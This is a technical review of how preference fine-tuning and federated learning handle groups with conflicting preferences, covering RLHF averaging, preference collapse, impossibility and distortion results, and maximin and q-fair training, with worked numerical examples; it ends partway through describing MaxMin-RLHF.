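# Fine-tuning one model on many groups with conflicting preferences

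## Background: learning from preferences, and training a model together

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model's answers to fit human judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments come from many people, who disagree about politics, religion, manners and taste, often along lines of country, age or belief. All of their judgments are used to train the same model. If the training signal is an average of these judgments, a group that supplies few of them has little influence, and its preferences can disappear from the model's behaviour.

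In federated learning, a branch of machine learning that developed around phones and hospitals, many participants with different data train a model together. Each may end up with a better or worse model than it would have built alone. Researchers have spent years measuring who gains and who loses, and their results bear on what groups with conflicting preferences should share.

### From comparisons to a fine-tuned model

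The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model already trained to follow instructions by imitating good answers. People then compare two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples to imitate, 33,000 prompts with comparisons, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Current pipelines have more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but models still learn style and other hard-to-specify preferences through preference fine-tuning.

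To learn from comparisons, developers need an account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. A reward model is a language model modified to output such a score for any prompt and answer. Developers train it by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, which pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

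Nothing in this loss records who made a comparison. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out the consequence. If group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and prefers A to B with probability p(u), the reward model fits the mixture

p = Σᵤ η(u) · p(u).

Suppose one group supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers A 70% of the time, while another supplies 20% and prefers A only 20% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 of the pooled comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A about 0.41 points higher than B, a modest lead that doesn't show the second group's strong preference for B.

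In the last step developers optimize the policy, which is the language model seen as a distribution π over answers. They look for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π₀ the model before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. A larger β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a smaller β lets it follow the reward further. The problem has an exact solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give as

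π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) scaling the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The choice of β strongly affects the smaller group in the example. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives them equal odds. With β = 1, the trained policy answers A 60% of the time, the same proportion as in the pooled comparisons. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy answers A 98% of the time. The people who mostly want B supplied a fifth of the training data but then get B in fewer than one in fifty replies.

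*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut that fits the policy to the comparisons directly, with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google with phones in mind. The photos and messages on a phone would make good training data, but much of it is private. In their scheme each participant, or client, keeps its own data, and a central server maintains a single global model that all clients share. Clients can equally be hospitals or, in work on opinions, a country's survey respondents. The standard algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), and one round of it runs as follows:

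1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes and sends back the new parameters.
3. The server averages the parameters, weighting each client by its amount of data, and the result is the next global model:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ.

Here wₖ are the parameters from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total. Over many rounds, the procedure reduces the average error across all examples. The weights nₖ / n play the same role as the shares η(u) in pooled comparisons, so a client with 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight.

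Averaging the parameters of neural networks can work well when the networks start training from the same point. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points, and the averaged network performed badly. When both networks started from the same point, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either of them. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client from the same global model in each round.

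The plainest alternative is a local model, which a client trains on its own data alone. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, treat the two as opposite baselines. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, no method beats FedAvg by more than a constant factor. If the clients have nothing in common, the same holds for local training. Real cases fall somewhere between, at a point that depends on heterogeneity, or how far the clients' best models lie from one another. Chen and colleagues measure it by the average squared distance from those models to a common centre:

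R² = min over w of Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · ‖wᵢ* − w‖²,

where wᵢ* is the model that client i would have with unlimited data of its own.

A personalized model fits one client but still draws on what the others have learned. *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2026) states the aim as choosing separate parameters for each client to minimize a weighted sum of the clients' own errors. Minimizing that sum alone is the same as training each client's model separately, so the method has to introduce the sharing, for instance by penalizing any client's model that moves far from a common reference. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) describes another approach, in which the global model is trained first and a copy is then fine-tuned on each client's data.

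### Does joining pay?

Federated learning is a useful comparison because a client could in principle decline to take part, so researchers have had to ask whether each client does better training with the others than alone. The original reasons for federated learning, privacy and slow connections, matter much less to a company that holds all its preference data in one place.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, use the example of hospitals that want to estimate how well a procedure works. A hospital with few patients gets a noisy estimate. Combining estimates reduces the noise, but because patients differ between hospitals, the shared estimate is biased to some degree for each one. In one of their worked examples, two small players have 5 samples each and a large one has 25. When they train alone, each small player has an expected error of 2 and the large one has 0.4. Sharing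 one model lowers the small players' errors to 1.55 and raises the large player's slightly, to 0.41. When all three have 25 samples, sharing doubles everyone's error from 0.4 to 0.8, a case of negative transfer (doing worse after training with others than alone). Donahue and Kleinberg point out that such comparisons are informative even when nobody can leave. A demographic group whose members' judgments are used to train a chatbot usually cannot leave.

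A model that performs well on average may still perform badly for a particular participant. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, a bound on the average excess error guarantees only that the excess error of a client with 1% of the data is at most a hundred times that bound. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users and compared it with models trained on each user's posts alone. The local model was more accurate for 7,377 users, about 9%. Yu and colleagues describe these users as outliers who wrote short, repetitive posts unlike anyone else's, which a local model could learn easily. They were not the users whose words the global model predicted worst.

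Some researchers have already applied this setup to language models. In *PluralLLM* (2025), each client is a group of people, and the groups jointly train a model that predicts their preferences without sharing their data. *APPA* (2026) trains the policy itself. Each country or demographic group acts as one client, scores the policy's answers, and returns rewards for the server to combine. Treating groups as clients is easy, but the older findings may not hold for them, because most concern errors in predicting words or recognizing images, while two groups can want opposite answers to the same question.

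### Two meanings of "minority"

A statistical minority is a group that supplies a small share of the training data. The worst-served group is the one with the lowest score under the current model, whatever its size. Often they are the same group. In the example with 5, 5 and 25 samples, the small players have nearly four times the large player's error, even though joining helped them.

But language models don't always reflect larger groups better than smaller ones. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model long since superseded, Protestants scored 0.675, slightly lower than Orthodox Christians (0.679), Mormons (0.680) and Jews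 (0.687), all far smaller groups in the United States. The gap was wider in politics, where conservatives scored 0.683 and the much less numerous "very liberal" respondents scored 0.711. People aged 65 and over, a large part of the population, were among the groups that all nine models reflected poorly.

Part of the explanation may be how far a group's preferences agree with the population's. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) reports a study of coffee ratings in which the researchers let training move the model further from its starting point, much as a smaller β would. Under one of the methods they tested, the population as a whole then fared better, but women and people aged 45 and over fared worse. When comparing pairs of coffees, both groups tended to have the opposite preferences to the population.

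The distinction matters in practice because giving extra weight to small groups would not help the Protestants in the survey example, whereas a maximin objective, which trains the model for whichever group scores lowest, may favour a large group.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF aims at the average preference and so treats disagreement as noise. It defines three other targets for a model meant to serve people who disagree.

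An Overton-pluralistic model covers the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of views the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model takes a perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, as an extra input and gives an answer that faithfully reflects it. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen reference population is.

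On the earlier question, the pooled comparisons favour A by 60 to 40. An Overton-pluralistic model would give both A and B in a single reply, provided both are reasonable. A steerable model would answer B when a user asks for the second group's view. If the population's own answers also split 60 to 40, a distributional model would answer A in about six replies out of ten. The policy with β = 0.1 answers A 98% of the time, far above that target.

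All three require developers to make a choice. They have to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance. They have to decide which perspectives a user can request, and broad labels invite stereotypes. To match a distribution, they must first choose the population, and the model will then often express harmful opinions that many people in it hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that one system can pursue several of these aims. Each aim still needs its own evidence. For example, if a model's answers change when it is given a group's name, that does not show that it represents the group correctly.

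### Four views on what to share

Researchers have proposed four arrangements for groups that disagree. The first is one model for everyone, trained on averaged preferences, as in FedAvg and ordinary RLHF. The second also uses a single model but trains it for the worst-served group. In the third, groups share most of a model and each adds its own part, so they can train together where they agree and still get different answers where they disagree. In the fourth, groups that differ enough stop sharing and train separate models.

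## First view: train one model on everyone's averaged preferences

Ordinary RLHF already trains one model on averaged preferences. Several theorems published since 2023 count against this approach, but some of the arguments in its favour still hold.

### The case for averaging

Pooling gives every group more data. A group that supplies only a few hundred comparisons for training a language model is in a similar position to the small hospitals that gained by joining a larger one. Splitting the data also becomes harder when groups overlap. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* points out that K overlapping groups can intersect in up to 2ᴷ ways, so ten yes-or-no attributes, such as having children or working from home, could divide the comparisons into up to 1,024 sets.

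Pooling preferences works best when the groups want the same things, and on many prompts they probably do, since most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early RLHF projects, among trained labelers or between labelers and researchers. People therefore agreed on 63% and 77% of the comparisons. This is weak evidence of shared values, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The rates also don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness or close calls rather than conviction.

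One model is also simpler to check, since a developer who serves sixty groups with sixty models has to test all of them for errors and dangerous answers. A shared model also needs no information about who is asking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give this as a main reason to use a single model, because developers often can't observe what type of user they are serving. They add that a single model may be better wherever a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

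The last argument is moral. If each person's score for an answer measures how satisfied they would be with it, the answer with the highest average score gives the greatest total satisfaction, with everyone counted equally. Shirali and colleagues support this with a theorem. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group doesn't change the data. A sound rule for combining groups should therefore choose the same answer after such a shift. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages do this.

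A maximin objective fails this condition because adding a constant to one group's scores can change its choice. Suppose one group scores A at 3 and B at 2, and another of equal size scores A at 1 and B at 3. The lowest score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so maximin chooses B. If we add 5 to both of the second group's scores, the lowest score becomes 3 for A and 2 for B, and maximin switches to A. B has the higher average both times. Protecting the lowest score therefore requires deciding where each group's zero lies, which comparisons alone can't determine. The theorem does allow unequal weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They call this choice a social and political question.

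### From a split vote to a one-sided policy

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who always prefer answer A, and 20% from people who always prefer B. If the reward model scores A higher than B by d, its average loss is

−0.8 · log σ(d) − 0.2 · log σ(−d).

The loss is smallest where σ(d) = 0.8, so d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Chakraborty and colleagues call this implicit averaging because the group weights follow from who supplied the data, and nobody chose them.

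The reward model would learn the same gap of ln 4 from a population in which everybody is nearly undecided and picks A four times out of five, because anonymous comparisons between A and B would look the same as those from the divided population. A policy that always answered A would suit the nearly undecided population well, but in the divided population it would fail one person in five every time.

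Policy training then widens the gap. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of A against B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(d/β), which here is 4 to the power 1/β. From even starting odds, the result depends on the KL penalty as follows:

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of replies giving B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
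| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about one in a million |

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy almost never gives the answer that a minority prefers. They calculate that with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, an answer preferred more than 70% of the time makes up more than 99% of replies. With no penalty, the policy always gives the majority's answer, even when the split is 51 to 49.

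Xiao and colleagues worry more about the starting model. If it already favours A by 99 to 1, the policy at β = 1 favours A by 396 to 1. If it favours B by 99 to 1, the trained policy still gives B in 96% of replies, although four people in five want A. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probabilities for the two were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is the reason, because the probability of a response shrinks with every added word. However, they compared particular wordings, and many wordings can express the same opinion, so their results don't show how strongly the model favours one opinion over another.

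Developers can reduce collapse while still using a single averaged reward model. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output. The best policy then gives each answer in proportion to exp(r), which means 80% A and 20% B in the example, regardless of what the starting model preferred. When they applied the term to all responses, a small model, OPT-1.3B, produced largely unnatural text. They then limited the term to responses that the starting model was reasonably likely to give. For Llama-2-7B, this version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

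Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, preserve the disagreement one step earlier, by learning a collection of reward functions. For any two answers A and B, they require the fraction of functions that score A higher to match the fraction of annotators who prefer A. In the example, one function in five would score B higher. The method doesn't require data on who made each comparison.

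Defenders of ordinary training have two replies. First, Xiao and colleagues themselves say that learned reward models often overfit, so their scores may be on the wrong scale, and dividing by β can correct this. A β below 1 then needn't exaggerate anybody's real preferences. Second, always giving the majority's answer can produce more total satisfaction. If people are satisfied only by their own preferred answer, a policy that matches the 80/20 split satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of requests, while a policy that always answers A satisfies 80%. Anyone who wants the greatest total, and thinks everybody cares equally, should prefer the collapsed policy. To object to it, one has to reject that aim or show that the minority cares more.

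### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single reward model must misrepresent some group. Their proof needs three premises:

1. The reward is linear. Each answer has a list of numerical features whose overall size is at most D, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Groups differ only in their weights, φ.
2. Data are unlimited, so sampling causes no error and the fitted weights φ* reproduce the size-weighted mixture of the groups' preferences.
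3. One group is distinct. The distance between two groups is the total variation between their preferences, which for a single pair of answers is the difference in how often they choose A. Some group u must lie farther from a group j than any other group does, by a margin ε greater than zero.

It follows that the fitted weights miss group u's own weights by at least

‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D),

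where η(u) is the group's share of the comparisons. The factor 1 − η(u) has a simple meaning when there are only two groups, since ε is then just the distance between them. In the earlier example, the larger group chose A 70% of the time and the smaller one 20%, a distance of 0.5. The pooled figure of 60% lies 0.4 from the smaller group, which is 0.5 × 0.8, and 0.1 from the larger group, which is 0.5 × 0.2.

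The theorem carries this error over to the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap as the value of the policy that would be best for that group alone, minus the value of the shared policy, both measured by the group's own reward with the KL penalty included. They show that

gap(u) ≥ (C / β²) · ε · (1 − η(u)),

where C depends on the features and on how smoothly the objective behaves. The bound grows as a group becomes more distinct, as its share of the data falls, and as β shrinks.

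The impossibility result rules out only a single reward model, so training a single policy is still possible. Chakraborty and colleagues train one with MaxMin-RLHF, which uses a separate reward model for each group. The gap in the theorem is between the shared policy and the one each group would have chosen for itself. When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, every shared policy, including a maximin policy, has a positive gap for at least one of them. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that another shared policy would have been fairer.

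The "minority" in the proof also need not be small. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the group farthest from the others, and its size enters only through 1 − η(u). The second premise is also an idealization. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models can't in general be written as one Bradley-Terry model, so a real reward model usually can't reproduce the mixture exactly, even with unlimited data.

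Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how well a single reward model predicts two groups' choices as their shares of the data change. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a different preference prompt for each group.

| Ratio of groups in training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

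The reward model's accuracy on the smaller group falls 22 points as the ratio of group sizes goes from 1:1 to 2:1, and only 7 more by 10:1. At 10:1 it is below 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy on the larger group stays near 0.72 in all the unequal mixtures.

A developer could easily miss this. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be 0.686 at 1:1 and 0.689 at 10:1, because accurate predictions for the larger group would offset the errors for the smaller one.

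The trained policies followed the same pattern. For three pairs of groups, GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original model, Tulu2-7B, judging by the smaller group's preferences. With equal shares, the trained policy won 52% to 54% of the time. At 10:1 it won 45% to 46%, so by this measure preference training left the smaller group worse off than no preference training. The test used only 50 prompts, and the win rate didn't fall steadily between those two ratios.

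In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The trained model wrote long, positive reviews, even though a review can be both positive and short.

These were small models with simulated people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports the same kind of majority dominance in a controlled setting without noisy labels, so careless annotators can't explain the failure. When reward learning kept the different kinds of preference separate, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

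### Averaging votes is not averaging satisfaction

The moral case for averaging assumes that pooled training finds the answer with the highest average score. In general it doesn't. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that it beats another answer:

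BC(a) = average over b of P(a over b).

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 such students each lose one point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20 low-income students each gain ten. Mentioning it raises total satisfaction by 120 points, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20. The reward model learns the majority's preference because each student's vote counts equally, no matter how much they care.

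Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons are not always enough to determine which answer has the highest average score. They also note a known weakness of Borda voting: annotators may gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer defenders of averaging a reply, which is that the Borda ranking matches the average ranking if individual scores scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every answer. This condition fits random noise well but groups badly, because people who share a religion or an income level tend to depart from the average in the same direction on many related answers. Defenders can also reply that Borda counting usually gives less weight to extreme scores, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves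 warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Developers can at least detect how much disagreement is hidden in a reward model's scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of scores for each answer, using a dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The text itself explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges cut this to 13.4% for one variant of their method, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. The conflict here was between two sets of instructions, but the method needs no labels and could flag conflicts between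 groups too.

Shirali and colleagues accept the average score as the right target and ask how far standard training misses it. In one of their examples, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group scores a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second scores the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. Long and short both average 1.33, while medium averages 1. But medium beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so pooled training ranks it first, even though two of the three groups rank it second.

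The Borda ranking also depends on which answers people compare, which has nothing to do with their values. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. By changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, they could alter the ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top choice for 136. A modest change was enough in half of the 306 cases.

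Finding the true average requires some information about annotators. Shirali and colleagues show that even linking pairs of comparisons made by the same person allows an approximate correction. The most reliable method they discuss is to train a reward model for each group, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for a single policy. This method still produces one shared policy, but it loses much of the first view's simplicity because developers have to identify the groups.

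Defenders can answer that the error is often small. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on comparisons from three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on the anonymous data matched the true average on 89.6% of test cases. Training on comparisons where all three groups agreed raised this to 93.9%. Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model, improved by the same amount, from 67.4% to 71.7%. But groups that differ over length are an easy case, and the result may not hold for deeper disagreements.

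### How much satisfaction can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify the loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction that any permitted policy could reach to the average satisfaction that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method always reaches the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it may reach only half of it. This tests the first view by its own standard, average satisfaction, and ignores how satisfaction is distributed.

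In their model each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a person prefers A to B with probability σ(k · (u(A) − u(B))). The number k says how reliably choices follow satisfaction. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ).

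This is about 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.5 for k = 5. The proof uses a small minority that is fully satisfied by one special answer and by nothing else. The majority gets nothing from that answer and a little from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The special answer has by far the highest average satisfaction, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others.

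RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its distortion grows at least in proportion to k, roughly twice the unavoidable level for large k. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues build such a case from three answers. Most people love C, find A barely acceptable and get nothing from B, which only a tiny minority wants. Nearly all comparisons involve C, and because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C, training comes down to A or B, and it favors B even though most people prefer A.

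An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head votes. The result is still one policy for everyone, so a defender of the first view can adopt this method and give up only the single reward model.

Defenders mainly reply that distortion describes the worst case. The exponential example requires annotators to compare answers very unlike the starting model's own output, but in the standard pipeline they compare answers written by that model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case.

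Measured losses have so far been much smaller than the theory allows. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and turned them into one simulated comparison per person. The researchers calculated each group's distortion by dividing its satisfaction with its own best fixed mix of coffees by its satisfaction with the trained policy. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning it got about 78% of the satisfaction it could have had. The simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, and in that case the theoretical bound is infinite. However, the worst-served group's distortion was lower when coffees were chosen at random (1.12) and under a policy that took group membership into account (1.08).

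A second study in the same work gave a different result. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing sixteen personas, rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Nash learning again produced one policy for everyone. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.36 under this policy, compared with 1.74 for choosing at random and 1.07 for the group-aware policy. Two of the six answers were factually wrong and rarely anyone's favourite, but random choice picked them a third of the time. The coffees differed only in taste, so there were no wrong options for pooled votes to filter out.

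## Second view: train one model for the worst-served group

A model trained on pooled votes can leave one group much less satisfied than it could have been. Supporters of the second view still train a single model, but with a maximin objective, which maximizes the score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

### The egalitarian case

Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a developer who wants one model must decide how to combine the groups' preferences, even after learning each group's preferences accurately. They take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, citing the economist Amartya Sen. Under this rule, a society should make its least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. Applied to groups, the rule gives larger ones no extra weight.

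Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, argue instead that a developer who can't predict the mix of users can at least prepare for the worst mix. FedAvg minimizes the average error over the training data, but the people who supplied the data may not resemble the people who will use the model. A phone can join a training round only while it is charging and online. In their example, training reaches mainly expensive phones, 70% of them owned by technical users, but technical users own only 5% of the phones in general use.

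A third version compares the global model to a wireless network, whose operator wants high total traffic but also owes every user a decent connection. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a shared model should likewise perform decently for every client.

Mohri and colleagues call their aim "good-intent fairness." Their method stops training from fitting some groups at the expense of others, but they note that it doesn't correct the data. If salary records reflect discrimination against women, a model that predicts women's salaries accurately will reproduce the discrimination. Similarly, a maximin policy trained on preferences can serve a group only as well as the group's annotators represent it.

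### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri and colleagues replace the fixed weights of FedAvg with the worst possible weights:

min over w of max over λ of Σₖ λₖ · Lₖ(w),

where Lₖ(w) is the loss of client k under parameters w, and the weights λₖ are non-negative and add up to one. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst weights put everything on the client with the highest loss. Preparing for every possible mix of clients therefore comes to the same thing as minimizing the highest loss of any single client.

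The algorithm treats this as a game between two players. At each step, the learner moves the parameters to reduce the weighted loss, while an adversary shifts weight toward the clients with high losses. The final model uses the average of the parameters from all the steps. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the gap between this model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

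"Agnostic Federated Learning" illustrates the difference from averaging with two clients of equal size, where there is only one input and two possible labels. Client 1 always sees label 1, and client 2 sees each label half the time. Averaging predicts label 1 with probability 3/4, which gives client 1 a loss of log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 and client 2 a loss of log(4/√3) ≈ 0.84. The agnostic model predicts label 1 with probability 1/2, which gives both clients a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. This lowers client 2's loss by 0.14 but raises client 1's by 0.41, and more data would not change either figure.

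A test used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. One client held the records of the 413 people with doctorates, and the other held those of the remaining 32,148.

| Training | Accuracy, doctorate | Accuracy, no doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| Agnostic | 71.5% | 80.2% |
| Doctorate data only | 73.6% | 53.1% |

Agnostic training recovered about half of what the doctorate group lost by sharing a model. In a population with the same mix as the training data, that means about 8 more correct predictions for people with doctorates and about 656 fewer for everyone else.

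Agnostic training led to a similar trade-off in a next-word model trained on formal documents and conversations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Agnostic training cut perplexity on documents from 97.0 to 86.3, close to the 84.0 of a model trained on documents alone, but raised it on conversations from 62.5 to 78.5.

Overall accuracy doesn't always fall so much. On images of clothing, Mohri and colleagues raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy rose slightly too. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subsample of the images, accuracy on shirts rose from 66.0% to 71.4%, but overall accuracy fell by a percentage point.

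The guarantees weaken as the smallest client's dataset shrinks, because the adversary may put all the weight on a client whose loss the learner can barely estimate. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the guarantees are loose for phones, which typically hold a few hundred examples each. Mohri and colleagues suggest merging small clients into larger clusters and penalizing weights that are far from the clients' shares of the data.

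### Between the average and the worst case

Li and colleagues consider the agnostic objective rigid, because it attends only to the worst client and had been tested on only two or three clients at a time. Their alternative, q-fair federated learning, minimizes

Σₖ pₖ · Fₖ(w)^(q+1) / (q+1),

where pₖ is the client's ordinary weight and Fₖ its loss. The exponent q sets how much the badly served clients count. When we differentiate this sum, each client's update is multiplied by its loss to the power q. If one client's loss is twice another's and their ordinary weights are equal, the first counts the same at q = 0, twice as much at q = 1 and 32 times as much at q = 5. Setting q = 0 gives back the FedAvg objective, and a very large q gives the agnostic one.

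Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, vehicle sensor data, tweet sentiment and next-character prediction in Shakespeare. Each cell gives accuracy at q = 0, then at the chosen q.

| Data | Chosen q | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
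| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

On the vehicle data, the worst tenth of clients gained 27 points while the average stayed the same. The chosen values of q range from 0.001 to 5, so a developer has to tune q for each dataset.

A moderate q served the worst-served group better than the agnostic method, which is designed for that purpose. On the census data it reached 74.4% accuracy for people with doctorates, against 73.0% for agnostic training in the same setup, with almost the same average accuracy. Li and colleagues also tried giving every client equal weight regardless of how well the model served it, which protects small clients. This made accuracy more even on the training data but less even on the test data, probably because the model overfitted the clients with very few examples.

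These results only partly apply to values. A sensor reading has one correct label, so a model can improve for the worst-served client without getting worse for the others. But when two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, a shared policy can only serve one group better by serving the other worse.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues apply the maximin objective to the policy:

max over π of min over u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

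where rᵤ is the reward model of group u. Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to, so the first stage infers it from each person's choices:

1. Fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its assigned annotators.
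4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process converges.

In the second stage, each iteration calculates every group's score under the current policy, finds the lowest-scoring group, and updates the policy by reinforcement learning on that group's reward, with the KL penalty. Once that group's score has risen enough, another group may become the lowest-scoring.

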